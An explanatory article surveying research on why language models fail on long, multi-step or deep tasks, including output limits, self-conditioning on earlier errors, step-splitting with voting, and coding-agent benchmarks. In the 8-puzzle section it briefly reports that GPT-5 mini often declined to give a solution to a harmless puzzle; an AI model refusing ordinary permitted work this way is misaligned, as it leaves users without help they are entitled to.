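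A complete and well-formed answer can still be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) asks models to put information into JSON, a standard data format. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed the required structure 99.97% of the time. Among models that followed it more than 97% of the time, between 17% and 31% of the values were wrong. Checking only that a long answer has the right format and number of entries would miss these errors.

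### Giving the model tools

*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) argues that the Apple study revealed an "agentic gap", meaning that the models lacked tools for acting on their reasoning. In the paper's main demonstration, a model with tools got past the cliff where it had previously failed. The paper also describes how o4-mini and GPT-4o used tools, with behaviour ranging from carrying out a simple procedure to noticing and correcting mistakes.

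This is good evidence of what a model with tools can do, but like Lawsen's test with a Lua program, it changes the task. When the model writes a program and a computer runs it, the computer tracks the disks and produces the moves. This avoids the output limit, but it also removes copying slips and the gradual accumulation of errors, so success with the tool can't show which of these caused the earlier failure.

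A narrower test is to give the model a tool but still have it write the moves itself. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained state space models, an alternative to transformers, to use an external memory. On Tower of Hanoi, the models learned from small puzzles and then had to solve larger ones, but they did not get as far beyond their training sizes as they did on the other tasks. The paper points out that Tower of Hanoi is the only one of the tasks whose output grows exponentially with problem size. Even with the external memory, the models still had to write every move correctly. However, they were specially trained and of a different type from the models in the Apple study.

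Even calculation tools don't always remove a cliff. Srivastava and colleagues report that giving models a calculator or the ability to run Python code raised accuracy on their arithmetic tasks by 2 to 30 points, but accuracy still collapsed as the problems grew. A short program can add or sort a list of any reasonable length, so the remaining failures may have occurred outside the calculation itself, for example when the model copied a long list into the program or decided whether to use the tool.

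### Room to answer and room to reason

Raising a token cap gives a model more room both to reason and to answer. Rao and colleagues showed how much the reasoning can matter, using another invented operator, TARN, which is true only when both inputs are false. When instructed to reply with only "True" or "False", GPT-4o wrote about 8 tokens and got 33% of two-step chains right. When instructed to show its work, it wrote about 500 tokens and got all 30 right. The first replies were far below the cap and the required answer was a single word both times, so the improvement must have come from the written reasoning.

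In the main experiment, which also asked for a one-word answer, GPT-4o got 98% of three-step TARN chains right but only 36% of two-step ones. It answered the two-step problems almost immediately, but the longer ones prompted it to use a better method, writing out its reasoning in 321 tokens on average.

If a model succeeds after an experimenter raises the output cap, the old cap caused the failure, either by cutting off the answer or by cutting off reasoning the model needed to find it. To help separate the two, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, had each model write one long chain of thought, cut it at lengths from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, and asked for an answer at each point. The model always got a chance to answer, so any improvement at a later cut had to come from the additional reasoning.

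With this method, Wu and colleagues found that Nemotron-253B, an NVIDIA model, needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy when sorting 80 items than on a subset-sum problem of the same size. Subset sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target, is much harder than sorting for conventional algorithms in the worst case. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting needs many tokens because the answer is long and gives errors more chances to spread, while a model can often solve subset sum by examining a few promising combinations. Worst-case difficulty is also a poor guide to typical examples, which may be easy. Across 12 tasks and five models, the rank correlation between conventional complexity and reply length never exceeded about 0.21.

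Cutting a chain of thought short can reduce accuracy more than omitting it. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that a Gemini model solved 67% of a set of AIME problems with no written reasoning, but only 17% when its reasoning was cut short. Accuracy measured on truncated reasoning may therefore underestimate how well the model could do if it planned for a short reply.

Models can learn to fit their reasoning within an output cap. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), lowering the cap for the open-weight model Qwen3-4B from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 cut its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 62.4% to 31.9%. Versions trained to reason more briefly also used about 2,000 tokens but came within 1.4 points of the original model's accuracy at the higher cap, so shorter reasoning was enough to recover almost all of the lost accuracy.

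## Supplying the plan and splitting the work

A larger output budget lets a model write more, but the model still has to both plan the solution and carry it out. Some researchers have separated these jobs by putting the plan in the prompt, so that the model only has to follow it. Others have split a long task into many calls, so that no single reply has to be long.

### A running sum with nothing to plan

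Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt supplies the knowledge in a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the experimenter supplies the plan by naming one or more of the words. The model must look up their values, add them to a running total and report the new total.

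In the main experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave seven open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families one word per turn and required them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even though most of the smaller ones also started almost perfectly.

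First-turn accuracy overstates how well the models perform a single step, because the total starts at zero and the model has nothing to add. But the models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values, or only had to add two numbers. When they had to add a given number to a running total, accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the number up. The models seem to have difficulty keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

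### How earlier mistakes cause later ones

Sinha and colleagues also measured how often the models changed the total by the right amount on a given turn, even if the previous total was wrong, so each mistake counted only once. This accuracy still fell as the runs went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

Accuracy may fall over many turns because the text gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories had the same number of turns and the same format, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors.

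Both causes mattered. With a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the first turn, which suggests that length itself has an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong sums may be another wrong sum.

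Larger models overcame only the effect of length. Without reasoning, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors.

The Qwen3 reasoning models showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may have made them less likely to imitate the preceding text. The test also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their reasoning on the current turn did not refer to earlier answers. Ordinary chain of thought did not prevent self-conditioning in the Gemma 3 models.

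Asking models to check their previous total did not reliably help. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the check. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better in a test on Gemma 3 12B. Older turns can be deleted in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from them.

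Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake, because the history contains no mistakes before it. In Tower of Hanoi, one wrong move spoils the solution, so the position of the cliff depends on the first mistake in each answer. Self-conditioning could contribute there only through mistakes the model makes in its reasoning before it answers. It matters more in tasks where a model can recover from a mistake, or where the scoring gives partial credit.

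### How many steps fit in one reply

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and asked only for the final total. They searched for the longest list on which a model was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, got past six words. With reasoning, the scores varied widely.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied steps per error |
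|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 540 |

The last column assumes a constant error rate and no corrections. On that assumption, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet both get more than 99.9% of steps right.

The answer is a single number, so these limits do not come from writing out a long solution, though the reasoning can still be long. Sinha and colleagues gave reasoning models 32,000 tokens and considered this enough. For a list of 2,176 words, that is fewer than 15 tokens per word, so the cap may have limited GPT-5. The cap is unlikely to have limited Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had more than 260 tokens per word at the length where it reached its limit.

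Sinha and colleagues caution that a model can add numbers in any order, and that a transformer could in principle learn to sum the whole list in parallel. The 2,176 steps in GPT-5's score therefore did not have to happen one after another. They add that the turn-by-turn version avoids this problem, because the model receives each word only after answering the previous turn.

To make the single-reply task more sequential, they replaced the numbers with 2 × 2 matrices and asked for the product. Theorists believe that the depth needed for such a chain grows with its length. Without reasoning, even the largest models could not multiply two matrices, while reasoning models multiplied many more. But failing at two matrices does not show a limit on long chains. One product needs eight multiplications and four additions, most of which a network could do in parallel, so a single step may have been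 too hard.

These models all date from 2025, but newer ones still decline on other long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code that runs as a 3D world in which one event must lead to the next. On one set of tasks, scores at 13 stages fell to about a fifth of their short-task level for GPT-6 Astra and for Claude Fable 5.1 working in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra declined much less in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The models had to devise the world as well as make it run, so these results do not measure execution alone.

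### Asking for a few moves at a time

If long replies cause the failures, splitting a puzzle into short replies should prevent them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this on Tower of Hanoi with 3 to 10 disks, running each size ten times. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves, then sent the resulting position in a new prompt and asked for the next set. The model still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks.

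Since each reply was short, the output limit can't explain this result. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the failures to the structure of the larger puzzles, but accumulated errors could also explain them. At 99% accuracy per move, a model gets all 255 moves of an 8-disk puzzle right only 8% of the time, whether it writes them in one reply or in fifty. Splitting the work helps only if it makes the moves more accurate or lets someone correct the mistakes, and this experiment included no correction.

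The model also had to work out how to continue from the middle of the puzzle. The prompts were close to Apple's standard ones, which apparently gave the rules but no strategy. A related experiment suggests that this was difficult. Two copies of the model took turns, each receiving the other's latest moves, and they began to struggle with as few as 4 disks. In most runs they made only legal moves but lost track of which ones led forward, so they went back and forth without reaching the goal.

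Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve River Crossing with 100 pairs when it had the larger boat, but the hardest puzzles were small ones with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The model also used the most tokens on these. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain that such puzzles have very few valid solutions, and compare them to problems whose hardest cases fall between two ranges of easier ones.

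The comparison does not quite work, because the paper describes puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-person boat as easier, even though these have no solution under its own rule. But the small puzzles do leave the model little room for error.

### A million moves with voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model, and asked it for only one move per call.

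The prompt gave the rules, the current position, the previous move and this strategy:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

The strategy works for any even number of disks and never requires looking ahead. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and a program put both in the next prompt.

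Even one mistake per thousand moves would have ruined a run of this length, so MAKER sampled several answers for each move. It kept sampling until one answer had k more votes than any other. With k = 3, the first three answers settle the move if they agree. If one of them differs, the winner needs at least four votes.

Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples give the same wrong answer. The chance that the vote chooses correctly is

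1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the chance of completing s moves is this number to the power s. The table applies the formula to 20 disks.

| Required lead k | Success at p = 0.99 | Success at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 | almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | almost 100% |

At p = 0.99, increasing the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only about one vote larger. k grows with the logarithm of s, and the total number of calls grows in proportion to s × ln(s).

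The formula also shows why it makes sense to ask for one move at a time. If each call returns m moves, two votes agree only when all m moves match. For a given reliability, the expected cost rises by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1). At p = 0.99, that factor is 2.7 for chunks of 100 moves and about 23,000 for chunks of 1,000.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and in a preliminary test, two runs on the same 10,000 random steps never failed on the same step. MAKER also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones.

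Some errors were still correlated. One step needed 18 votes before the correct move won, because in several samples the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it.

MAKER shows that a model can make a million dependent moves correctly when a program stores the position between calls and the prompt contains the strategy, but not that the model could devise that strategy. In a preliminary experiment, the model itself split multiplication problems into smaller parts, with voting on how to split them as well as on the answers. The system solved every test problem that multiplied two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

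### Steps that voting cannot fix

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, examined whether the same approach works on Checker Jumping, the puzzle in which two rows of n checkers change places. The prompt supplied an optimal strategy. They compared three ways of solving the puzzle:

- **Single reply:** the model writes the whole solution.
- **Restarts:** the model does as many steps as it can, and a new call continues from the position it reached.
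- **One step per call:** each call receives only the current position and returns the next move and position.

One step per call generally worked best, including on Tower of Hanoi. Restarts also keep the context from growing without limit, so Pushkin and Abbé conclude that isolating the steps matters more than simply limiting context. On larger Checker Jumping puzzles, however, GPT-5.2 did better with restarts.

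As the puzzles grew, however, one-step calls failed too, because the model was wrong more than half the time on a few steps, though almost always right on most others. The hard steps differed from model to model. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step.

At the hard steps in Checker Jumping, which did not require clever planning, the models usually chose the right move but wrote the new position incorrectly. The position is a row of letters, and in a long block of identical letters, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. These are copying errors like those Dai and Fan observed, and they happened within a single step. Disks have different numbers, which probably makes their positions easier to copy. Giving each checker its own label might also help, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

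More votes can make such a step worse. If the right answer has a 40% chance and one wrong answer has 60%, a required lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and a required lead of ten selects it only 2% of the time. Once the wrong position wins the vote, the next call has no record of the old position and can't restore the missing checker. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

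Their remedy, LEAD, gives the model a little more context when the votes disagree:

1. The system asks for the next step several times. If all the answers agree, it accepts them.
2. If they differ, it asks for eight steps at once, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It discards continuations that contradict the step already taken.
3. It compares what the continuations give for the disputed step and accepts an answer that leads by three votes.

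With 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 was more likely to get its hardest step right when it started earlier. It got the step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two or three steps earlier.

The table compares LEAD with one-step calls that use MAKER's voting rule with a lead of three. A dash means the study reports no result.

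| Checkers per side | Moves | o4-mini, voting | o4-mini, LEAD | GPT-5.2, voting | GPT-5.2, LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% | – | – |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% | – | – |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | – | – | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | – | – | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | – | – | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 solved almost every puzzle with 14 or 16 checkers on each side, but few or none with 13, 15 or 17. Errors that accumulate at a constant rate can't produce this pattern, because success would then fall steadily as the number of moves increased. A single step that the model consistently gets wrong is enough to explain why it solved no puzzles of a given size.

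LEAD looks ahead only if its first samples disagree, so it misses an error that they all share. To reduce that risk for GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers, Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of first samples to 70. LEAD also uses more tokens than simpler methods. With 13 checkers, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per attempt with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million for voting and 460,000 for one-step calls without voting.

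### Legal moves without a plan

The 8-puzzle shows what can happen when an experimenter splits the work without supplying a strategy. It has eight numbered tiles in a 3 × 3 grid, and the player slides tiles into the empty space until they are in order. No starting position needs more than 31 moves. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on 50 of these puzzles.

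When asked for a complete solution, GPT-5 with reasoning solved 30% of the puzzles with its best prompt, which included worked examples of a search. The other models solved at most 8%. They failed mostly by making illegal moves, though GPT-5 mini often declined to give a solution.

Schepanowski and Ling then gave the models up to three more attempts at each puzzle they failed. A program found the last valid position before the failure, and the model continued from there. In the most helpful version, the prompt also described the error and stated the length of the shortest remaining solution. GPT-5's success rate rose to 68%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini reached 18% even without any comment on the error, so much of their gain came from extra attempts and saved progress.

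In the last experiment, the model did not have to check the rules. Each call gave it the current board, the previous move and a list of all legal moves, and it had to choose one. The program made the move and asked again, for up to 50 moves. None of the models solved any puzzles. GPT-5 returned to an earlier board in every run, which ended the attempt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs. GPT-5 mini often used all 50 moves but made little progress.

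Schepanowski and Ling see this as a failure of planning, since the models no longer had to work out which moves were legal. That is probably part of the explanation, but the format also made planning harder. A model that finds a 20-move solution in one reply can write it all down. Here it could pass on only the first move, so the next call had to find a solution again, perhaps a different one. The only history each call received was the previous move, so the model could avoid undoing that move but could not recognise a board from ten moves earlier. GPT-5's fall from 30% to zero therefore does not measure its planning ability alone.

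### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in more than the puzzle, as the table shows.

| Study | Moves per call | What the next call receives | Strategy in prompt | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | a fixed number | position | apparently not | none | fails from about 8 disks |
| *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* | 1 | position and previous move | yes | voting | solves 20 disks |
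| Pushkin and Abbé, with LEAD | 1, or 8 if votes disagree | position; the previous one too if votes disagree | yes | voting with lookahead | o4-mini solves 76% with 13 checkers per side |
| Schepanowski and Ling, last experiment | 1 | board, legal moves and previous move | no | none | solves no 8-puzzles |

Small chunks usually make each reply more reliable. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models choose an agent's next actions, reports that every model became less accurate when it had to predict three actions instead of one. But smaller chunks do not always improve results over a whole task. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the model did per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best with either very small or very large ones. In this experiment, earlier turns stayed in the context, whereas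 each MAKER call started with a fresh context.

The information each call receives matters as much as the size of the call. In Tower of Hanoi, the position, the previous move and a two-line strategy determine the next move. The 8-puzzle has no such simple rule, so a model choosing one move at a time also needs its plan or a record of the boards it has visited. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes keeping the context short by compressing earlier work, on the hypothesis that models reason more reliably that way. In the 8-puzzle, the risk is that a summary omits both the plan and the visited boards.

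Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured how strongly a model depends on a value it carries forward. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, processed a series of records and numbered each one, making no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When every later message stated the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

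Irrelevant text before each record also disrupted the numbering, causing errors in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. When Serval added the correct count before each record, no run had an error, whereas neutral text of the same length did not help. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable, and in 5 of 15 runs the model never returned to the right number. These results support giving a model its current state explicitly at every step. But they come from one small model and a very simple value, and the reminders were always correct. In MAKER and LEAD, the state comes from the model itself, so a mistake can persist unless the system catches it before the next call.

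Voting catches mistakes that vary from sample to sample, and lookahead can catch some that recur across samples, but neither supplies a missing strategy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* avoids that problem by choosing a task with a known rule, and leaves open which real tasks people could divide into such simple steps.

### What splitting changes at once

A one-step call shortens the reply, the context and the chain of dependent steps that the model must complete before answering. MAKER changed all three and added voting, so its success does not show which one had caused models to fail when they wrote the whole solution. The result is consistent with explanations based on output length, misread context, serial depth or accumulated errors.

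Other results narrow the possible explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at about 8 disks even with short replies, so a limit on reply length was not its only problem. Sinha and colleagues used false histories that kept length constant and showed that the content of the context also matters. In Checker Jumping, GPT-5.2 failed on single steps even when it had only to read the current position and make one move. Splitting the puzzle further could not have helped, because the remaining difficulty was copying a row of identical letters.

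## Deeper problems with short answers or matched context

In Tower of Hanoi and in the mazes that Ramezanali and colleagues used, deeper problems also need longer answers. Other experiments require deeper reasoning but keep the final answer to one digit or one word, or compare runs with similar context lengths. If accuracy still collapses when the answer is short, answer length can't be the cause. The reasoning may still be long, however. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that on some problems the number of reasoning tokens has to grow with the input.

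### Proofs with a one-digit answer

In the Prolog study, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked models to answer 1 for a provable statement and 0 for an unprovable one. Half of the 200 problems at each depth were provable, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. They made statements unprovable by altering one fact the proof needed.

All eight models were almost perfect on shallow proofs, and most were close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 through depth 12, fell sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at 22. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to depth 16 but scored only 67% at depth 20. If it guessed on the problems it couldn't solve, it solved about a third of them at that depth.

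Even that may be an overestimate. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 of 100 statements unprovable, but its reasoning summaries identified the altered fact in only 34 cases. Some of the other summaries gave a provable fact as the reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro called 97 of the 100 provable statements unprovable, so its 91 correct "unprovable" answers are poor evidence that it checked anything.

The depth figure also understates how fast the problems grow, because depth is only the length of the longest path through the proof. The proof branches, and the model has to establish every condition on every branch. The table gives median sizes.

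| Depth | Rules | Facts | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 197 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 14 | 320 | 869 | 8,319 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

Between depths 14 and 16, where Claude Opus 4.7's performance fell, the number of rules and facts doubled. A small, constant chance of error on each one could look like a cliff when plotted against depth, much as it does when plotted against the number of disks in Tower of Hanoi. Al-Negheimish and colleagues call the proofs simple and linear. The proofs are simple in that only one rule could establish each statement, so the model never has to backtrack, but a proof with more than 2,000 rules is not a single chain.

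### Whether the reasoning fitted

Most of the models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the Qwen models up to 82,000. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini averaged fewer than 20,000 at every depth. A few replies may still have reached the limit, but truncation is unlikely to explain most of Claude's failures. Claude also mostly answered "unprovable", and a truncated reply would usually contain no answer.

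The limit could still matter for a model that worked more thoroughly. A proof that repeats every rule and fact once is about as long as the prompt, which is roughly 17,000 tokens at depth 16 and 62,000 at depth 22. The first fits easily, but the second nearly fills the budget. Models that averaged under 20,000 tokens at depth 22 can't usually have written out the full proof. They may have done some checking without writing it down, but their false claims about missing facts suggest that they often stopped before finishing. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might help on deep proofs, but it probably wouldn't help much unless the models also worked differently, since they were using less than a third of the budget they had.

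### Questions of different depth about the same program

Because deeper proofs came with longer prompts, Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a second experiment. They wrote 50 programs and asked about each one at six depths, from 0 to 10, which kept the prompt at about 2,600 tokens. The table shows the average accuracy of four open-weight models.

| Depth | Original prompt, tokens | Original accuracy | Accuracy with 2,600-token prompts |
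|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

At depth 0, the model only needs to find a fact in the prompt. Surrounding that fact with about 2,500 tokens of other material lowered its score by nearly 14 percentage points. Increasing the depth from 0 to 10 in the same programs lowered it by another 17. Longer prompts therefore account for only part of the decline in the main experiment.

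This properly controls for the length of the text, because the researchers fixed that length before any model ran, but it doesn't control for the amount of work. A depth-10 question uses every rule in the program, while a depth-2 question uses only a few, so the number of rules to apply grows along with the length of the chain. The experiment also stopped at depth 10, well short of where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed, and included neither model. Two of the four models it did include were the Qwen3.5 models that tended to run out of tokens, so truncation may have lowered some of the scores.

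### Finding a path through a graph

Researchers were concerned about deep problems before reasoning models appeared. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) described "propagation error", in which a model makes one early mistake and then carries out the later steps correctly using the wrong values. These errors helped lower the share of fully correct answers as problems got deeper.

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, examined how far reasoning models had changed this. They first tested models on the hard questions in NLGraph, an older benchmark that asks whether a path connects two nodes in a graph. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had scored at most 83%, even with a chain of thought and a vote among several samples. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 scored 99% and 96%, although they also had to write out the path. GPT-4o and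 DeepSeek V3, which are not reasoning models, scored 75% and 79% with the same requirement.

But the NLGraph problems are shallow. Rameshkumar and colleagues measure depth by "lookahead". In a search that moves outward from the starting node, one link further each round, the lookahead is the number of rounds needed to determine which first step is right. It averages less than two in NLGraph's hard graphs. Rameshkumar's team built the Deep Reasoning Dataset, with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start. It has ten graphs for each combination.

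On these graphs, every model's accuracy dropped abruptly to zero or close to it. The drop came later for the two reasoning models, at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, or less when there were more branches. OpenAI's larger o3, which the researchers tried only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, solved 10% of the graphs with two branches and none with more. All of these models are now old, but the comparison shows that training them to reason moved the cliff to deeper problems without removing it.

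The propagation errors also remained. Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning in 20 cases where it wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 overlooked a link it needed partway along, and in 5 it missed one of the branches at the start. It then explored the wrong branch correctly, so the first mistake was usually a misreading of the list of links.

Truncation explains little of this. The researchers checked why each reply ended and found that the reasoning models rarely hit a limit and that their token use tended to fall at the largest lookaheads. V3 and GPT-4o did hit limits, so their results are harder to interpret.

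### A shorter answer and an earlier cliff

The graph task requires the model to give the whole path. To create a task with a one-word answer, Rameshkumar and colleagues turned the links into sentences with invented words, such as "If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf", and asked the model to name only the next step in a proof. Guessing succeeds half the time with two branches and a quarter of the time with four.

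With the shorter answer, the reasoning models fell towards these levels at lookaheads of roughly 16 to 32, much earlier than when they had to write the full path. The comparison isn't clean, because sentences take far more tokens than pairs of numbers, which made the prompts much longer.

Prompt length is also a problem within each task. A graph needs at least B × L + 1 nodes, where B is the number of branches and L is the lookahead. At a lookahead of 100, a graph with two branches needs at least 201 nodes, and one with 16 branches needs at least 1,601. Extra branches may have made the cliff come earlier partly because they made the list of links longer.

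The researchers also tested graphs made of a single chain, where there is nothing to search. Accuracy held up for longer but still dropped on long chains. But when the prompt listed the links in path order, every model was nearly perfect. The models still had to write out a path of the same length, so output length can't have caused the failures on shuffled lists.

Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is the limit. Ordering the list simplifies the reasoning, but it also removes the need to search, since the model can copy the path from top to bottom. With a shuffled list, the model has to find each link among hundreds of others, and it can't look for the next until it has found the one before. The links R1 overlooked suggest that finding them was at least part of the problem.

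### How deep real problems are

Rameshkumar and colleagues then asked how often problems this deep occur in practice. In a large graph of facts from Wikidata, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile, so nearly all pairs of nodes are easier than the graphs on which the reasoning models failed. In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, the median length is 16 lines and the 75th percentile is 32, which is the range in which the models failed at proof planning.

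The researchers conclude that the models can handle most real cases, with a long tail that they can't. By their own figures, a quarter to a half of the proofs would be too hard for the models. But they treat the number of lines in a proof as the amount of lookahead it requires, and a mathematician can often see the next line without following every alternative to its end. Also, pairs of nodes taken from a database are not a sample of the questions people ask.

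In a more direct test, models had to find an error introduced by changing one line of a real proof. Accuracy dropped abruptly on longer proofs. The models also reported errors in unaltered proofs, so some of the decline may come from noise in the collection of proofs.

### Chains of code repairs

The same decline appears in newer models on practical work. *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a web application with some features removed, along with a working version they could use but whose code they couldn't read. The agents had to restore the missing features. A program then checked the result by replaying recorded clicks and keystrokes.

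The researchers set the depth by removing between one and eight features that depend on one another. In a project-planning application, for instance, a user must log in before creating a board and create a board before editing a card on it. The repair counts as a success only if the whole sequence works. The average success rate across nine models fell from 83.4% with one feature removed to 23.1% with eight.

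If each repair succeeded independently 83.4% of the time, all eight would succeed 23.4% of the time. That is almost exactly the observed figure, but the models included in the average differ widely.

| Model | One repair | Eight repairs | Eight repairs, if errors only compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 32% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 32% | 51% |

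The three best models declined faster than compounding predicts. Part of the gap could be chance, since there were only 50 tasks with one repair and 25 with eight.

Kim and colleagues suggest that agents struggle to combine repairs while preserving the dependencies between them. But the agents also did less checking per repair when they had more repairs to make, which may have made each repair less reliable even if the dependencies caused no trouble. According to the activity logs, the agents took only about twice as many steps for eight repairs as for one, although the amount of code to restore grew 9.3-fold. They looked at the working application about 35 times when one feature was missing, but only about 8 times per feature when eight were missing.

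### Comparing runs with similar context lengths

Deeper repairs also exposed the agents to more text. The median prompt per step grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. To test whether this explained the decline, Kim and colleagues grouped the runs by average prompt size.

| Average prompt size | 1 repair | 4 repairs | 8 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 tokens | 82.6% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| 80,000–120,000 tokens | 77.0% | 39.5% | 22.5% |
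| 120,000–200,000 tokens | 54.5% | 33.3% | 23.1% |

Within the three groups, success fell by 31.5 to 58.4 percentage points. Most of the growth in prompt size happened by the fourth repair, but success kept falling after that. Both results are evidence against longer context alone causing the decline.

These results can't show how much context contributed. The researchers chose the prompt length in the Prolog experiment, but here the prompt grew as the agent worked, so its length depended partly on how the run was going. An agent that needs more than 120,000 tokens for a single repair may be dealing with an unusually large application or may already be in difficulty. Either would explain why such runs succeed only 54.5% of the time, and why the fall in that group looks smaller. Some eight-repair runs may also have short prompts because the agent gave up early.

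The groups also pool nine models, which may use different amounts of context. When Kim and colleagues compared runs on the same task, those with longer prompts did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.11. Better models or more thorough work could lengthen the prompt and also raise the success rate, so the correlation doesn't show that long prompts help.

Even if context were matched perfectly, the cause of the remaining decline would be unclear. Eight repairs involve more code than one, more chances to make a mistake and more dependencies. The study has no tasks with eight unrelated repairs, so it can't separate the effect of dependencies from that of having more to do.

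### Sudden and gradual declines

Larger benchmarks help show how common cliffs are. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of generated problems.

| Pattern | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall | Sudoku, N-Queens, Tower of Hanoi, matrix chains | Sudoku accuracy fell from 80–90% on 4 × 4 grids to below 10% on 9 × 9 |
| Gradual fall | Arithmetic, sorting | Accuracy declined roughly in a straight line |
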